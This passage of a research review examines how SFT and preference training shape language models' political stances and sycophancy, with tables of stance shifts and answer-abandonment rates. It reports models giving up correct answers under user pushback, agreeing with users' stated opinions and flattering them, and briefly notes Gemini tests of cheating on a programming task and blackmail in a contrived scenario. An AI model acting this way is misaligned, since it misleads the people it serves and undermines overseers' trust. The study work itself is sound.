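| Qwen 3 4B after WildChat | Support | −0.02 | 0.44 | 0.15 |
| Qwen 3 4B after WildChat | Oppose | 0.01 | 0.23 | 0.00 |
| Llama 3 3B after Alpaca | Support | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| Llama 3 3B after Alpaca | Oppose | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.02 |

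Preference training can clearly change a model's stances when the two responses in each pair differ in stance. After SFT on WildChat, DPO changed stances most, SimPO changed them less and only towards support, and PPO barely changed them. The paper attributes PPO's stability to its KL penalty.

The Alpaca results complicate that explanation. With the same penalty, PPO moved the Alpaca-trained model towards opposition by 0.36, more than DPO did. PPO learns only from answers that the policy writes, and a model that mostly refuses produces few clear stances to reward, so the earlier SFT data may matter as much as the penalty. This result needs repeating, however, because the paper prints exactly the same stance changes for an Alpaca-trained Qwen model, which is almost certainly a copying error.

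The training settings also make it hard to rank the methods. DPO's learning rate was 20 times that of PPO and SimPO, which could explain much of its lead on the synthetic pairs. The learning rate can't be the only influence, because SimPO moved stances more than DPO on two of the three UltraFeedback topics with the rates unchanged.

The paper appears to describe beta's effect in DPO backwards. It says a smaller beta keeps DPO closer to the reference model and a larger one allows stronger updates. In DPO's derivation, a smaller beta lets the ideal policy move further from the reference model. The paper describes beta correctly for PPO, which has the same goal.

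Bhatia and colleagues report that runs with different betas confirmed their account of DPO. Brief training could produce their results because DPO's gradient is initially proportional to beta, although common optimisers cancel much of the difference. In that case, the runs would show how fast the policy moved at first but not where it would end up.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, controlled the opinions in the data more precisely. They chose survey questions on which the majorities of two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, gave different answers. They then took pretrained Llama, Qwen and OLMo models and trained them on mixtures containing from 0% to 100% of one group's answers. On questions covered in training, the models exaggerated any imbalance in the data. The size of the exaggeration depended more on the sequence of training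 methods than on the choice of model, and was smallest when GRPO came last.

They also tested whether later training could remove a political leaning learned in SFT, using 11 Llama checkpoints whose answers ranged from fully Republican to almost fully Democratic. A second round of SFT on a roughly balanced mixture made all of them even-handed. With DPO, balanced data left the checkpoints close to where they started, and the most one-sided ones needed a clear majority of opposing answers to become even-handed.

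These results seem to conflict with the finding by Murthy and colleagues that the starting model matters most. But Liu, Xu and colleagues trained models directly on the opinions they later measured, whereas UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF contain little about how to review a friend's cake. The starting model probably matters more when the training data have little to do with the behaviour being measured.

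### Sycophancy from apparently neutral pairs

Blank and colleagues measured one form of sycophancy by letting a model answer an MMLU question correctly and then having the user object. The 11 objections ranged from "Are you sure?" to demands that the model correct itself. The score is the share of answers the model changed to a wrong one. Every model in the study could answer all 1,000 questions correctly, so differences in knowledge did not affect the comparison.

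The team trained Olmo 3's 7B SFT checkpoint separately on each of the two kinds of pairs in its preference data. In one kind, a GPT model judged the responses. In the other, the chosen response came from Qwen3 32B and the rejected one from Qwen3 0.6B.

| Training after SFT | Correct answers abandoned |
|---|---|
| None | 12.5% |
| DPO on GPT-judged pairs | 21.1% |
| DPO on large-over-small pairs | 38.1% |
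| DPO on large-over-small pairs with labels swapped | 0.6% |
| DPO on the full dataset | 31.6% |
| DPO on the full dataset, then RLVR | 33.0% |
| SFT on the full dataset's chosen responses | 21.3% |

The large-over-small pairs had about three times the effect of the GPT-judged ones. The trained model also became far more sycophantic than Qwen3 32B, which wrote the chosen responses and gave way only 13.6% of the time. The 0.6B model gave way 0.6% of the time. Llama similarly went further than its examples in the experiment with bold headings. Swapping the labels isn't a practical fix, because it also cut MMLU accuracy to 39.3%.

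Changing the loss did not help. KTO, IPO, SimPO, ORPO and two versions of APO produced rates between 32% and 45%, slightly or well above DPO's. The choice of preference pairs mattered more. Tülu 3's rate fell from 11.4% to 7.0% after its own DPO stage, which used GPT-judged pairs, but rose to 27.0% when the team replaced the responses with ones from the two Qwen3 models.

The Olmo 3 preference data that increased sycophancy showed little sign of rewarding it. Only 11 examples in the dataset involved a user correcting a fact, and none of them rewarded a model for giving in. A judge model found that 5.9% of chosen responses and 6.4% of rejected ones agreed with a view the user had expressed. When only one response in a pair endorsed a user's false premise, it was the chosen one 10.6% of the time. Removing the 60,000 most suspicious pairs did not reduce sycophancy. Training on 75,000 random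 large-over-small pairs matched the full dataset's effect, so no small group of bad examples seems to be responsible.

Blank and colleagues argue that the student learns the difference in sycophancy between the two models that wrote the responses. Across 15 pairs of models, the logarithm of the ratio of their sycophancy rates explained 76% of the variation in the student's rate. A pair of OLMo 2 models in which the smaller model is more sycophantic supports this claim. Training the student to prefer the smaller model's answers raised its rate from 12.5% to 17.9%, while training it to prefer the larger model's answers gave a rate of 11.9%.

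Other pairs don't fit this pattern. Qwen3 14B gives way to objections slightly less often than Qwen3 4B (5.3% against 6.7%), yet training the student to prefer the 14B model's answers doubled its rate to 24.5%, and the reverse preference lowered it to 6.6%. The student may have learned some other trait that comes with size in the Qwen family. Larger models tend to follow instructions better, and several of the objections include an instruction to correct the answer. Some of the measured sycophancy could therefore be instruction-following, though none of the experiments tested this.

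### Sycophancy before preference training

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026), a broader study, reaches a different conclusion about where sycophancy comes from. It applies three tests to every main checkpoint of Olmo 3 7B, Tülu 3 8B and SmolLM3 3B. The first measures how often a model abandons correct answers to mathematics and medical questions when a user pushes back. The second measures how often it agrees with opinions the user has stated, and the third measures flattery and lack of candour in personal advice. All figures are percentages.

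| Model | Test | Pretrained | After SFT | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 | Pushback | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| Olmo 3 | Opinions | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Olmo 3 | Advice | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| Tülu 3 | Pushback | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Tülu 3 | Opinions | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
| Tülu 3 | Advice | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |
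| SmolLM3 | Pushback | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| SmolLM3 | Opinions | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| SmolLM3 | Advice | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |

Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. The models' scores after SFT were already at least 92% of their scores after preference training. Yang and colleagues conclude that pretraining and SFT are the main sources of sycophancy.

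That percentage somewhat understates the effect of the later stages. In the opinion test, a model that ignored the user's views would agree about half the time, so the baseline is 50%. After SFT, Tülu 3 already had 83% of its later excess over that baseline. The largest increase in the later stages was in Olmo 3, whose agreement with users' opinions rose by 11.7 points during reinforcement learning, though the source of that increase is unclear.

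Both studies found that, after DPO, Olmo 3 gave way to pushback more often and Tülu 3 less often. They differ greatly on the size of the increase for Olmo 3, possibly because they used different kinds of objection. Blank and colleagues found that when the user named a specific wrong answer, Olmo 3 already gave way 97.5% of the time after SFT and 96.7% after DPO. DPO made a difference only when the user objected without suggesting an alternative. The broader study used increasingly forceful rebuttals, some with justifications and citations, so many of the models that would give way may already have done so after SFT.

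Yang and colleagues also looked for sycophancy in the training data. They found a direction in each model's internal activations that separates agreeing with a user's opinion from disagreeing, then measured how strongly each training example activated it. SFT and preference examples had similar average scores, but Olmo 3 was trained on 17 times as many SFT examples as preference examples. The four highest-scoring datasets for each model also came from SFT. The measure may partly reflect tone, because high-scoring examples often contained cheerful words such as "glad".

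SFT also depends on preferences, because models that had been through preference training wrote many of the SFT answers, as ChatGPT wrote the refusals in WildChat. An experiment that finds a behaviour after SFT can therefore show when the new model acquired it, but not whether an earlier model's preference training first produced it.

### Safety behaviour in Gemini

Open models are fairly small, so it is useful to compare them with a frontier model. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* (2026) compares versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash that received only SFT after pretraining with the production models, which also went through later stages such as reinforcement learning. The tests covered ethical dilemmas, refusals of harmful and harmless requests, cheating on a programming task, and answers to 50,000 real user prompts.

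The SFT-only models behaved much like the production models across the tests. This supports the view that the early stages of training determine much of a model's conduct, but the comparison doesn't separate the effects of SFT from those of pretraining. Google DeepMind calls the result surprising, doesn't extend it to other model families and warns that it may not hold for later Gemini models.

A follow-up by the same Google DeepMind team, *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail?*, reports that removing undesirable examples from SFT data often works poorly. The traits studied include blackmail in a contrived test, negative emotion and confusion about dates. As with Olmo 3's preference pairs, a trait can apparently persist after the examples that most obviously display it are removed.

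### Why stances can stay put while agreeableness changes

DPO's first gradient step moves the policy along the average difference between chosen and rejected responses. In ordinary preference data, the two responses to a political question usually take the same stance. When the stances differ, the judge may pick the supportive answer in one pair and the opposing answer in another, so these differences largely cancel in the average.

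A trait that differs consistently between the two writers does not average out across pairs. Suppose a dataset has 125,000 pairs, and the chosen response is more supportive of some policy by 0.5 in a random half of them and less supportive by 0.5 in the rest. The average difference will typically be about 0.0014. If the chosen response is more deferential by 0.02 in every pair, the average difference is 0.02, which is about 14 times as large, although no reader would notice it in a single pair. Large-over-small pairs are especially likely to have such consistent differences because the same model always writes the chosen response, whereas more of the writers' habits cancel in GPT-judged pairs.

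This account fits the results from Olmo 3 and Tülu 3, but nobody has identified the trait that carries the signal. It doesn't seem to be open agreement, which was no more common in the chosen responses than in the rejected ones. The internal measure used by Yang and colleagues scored chosen responses slightly higher than rejected ones for all three models, so there may be a difference that a judge model reading the text doesn't detect.

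The tests also differ in what the user reveals. Bhatia and colleagues asked about contested topics without telling the model anything about the user, while the opinion test begins with the user describing their background and beliefs. A model could keep the same stances in Bhatia and colleagues' test and still agree with both a religious user and a secular one in the opinion test. DPO raised Tülu 3's agreement with users in the opinion test by 7.2 points, mostly on philosophical questions.
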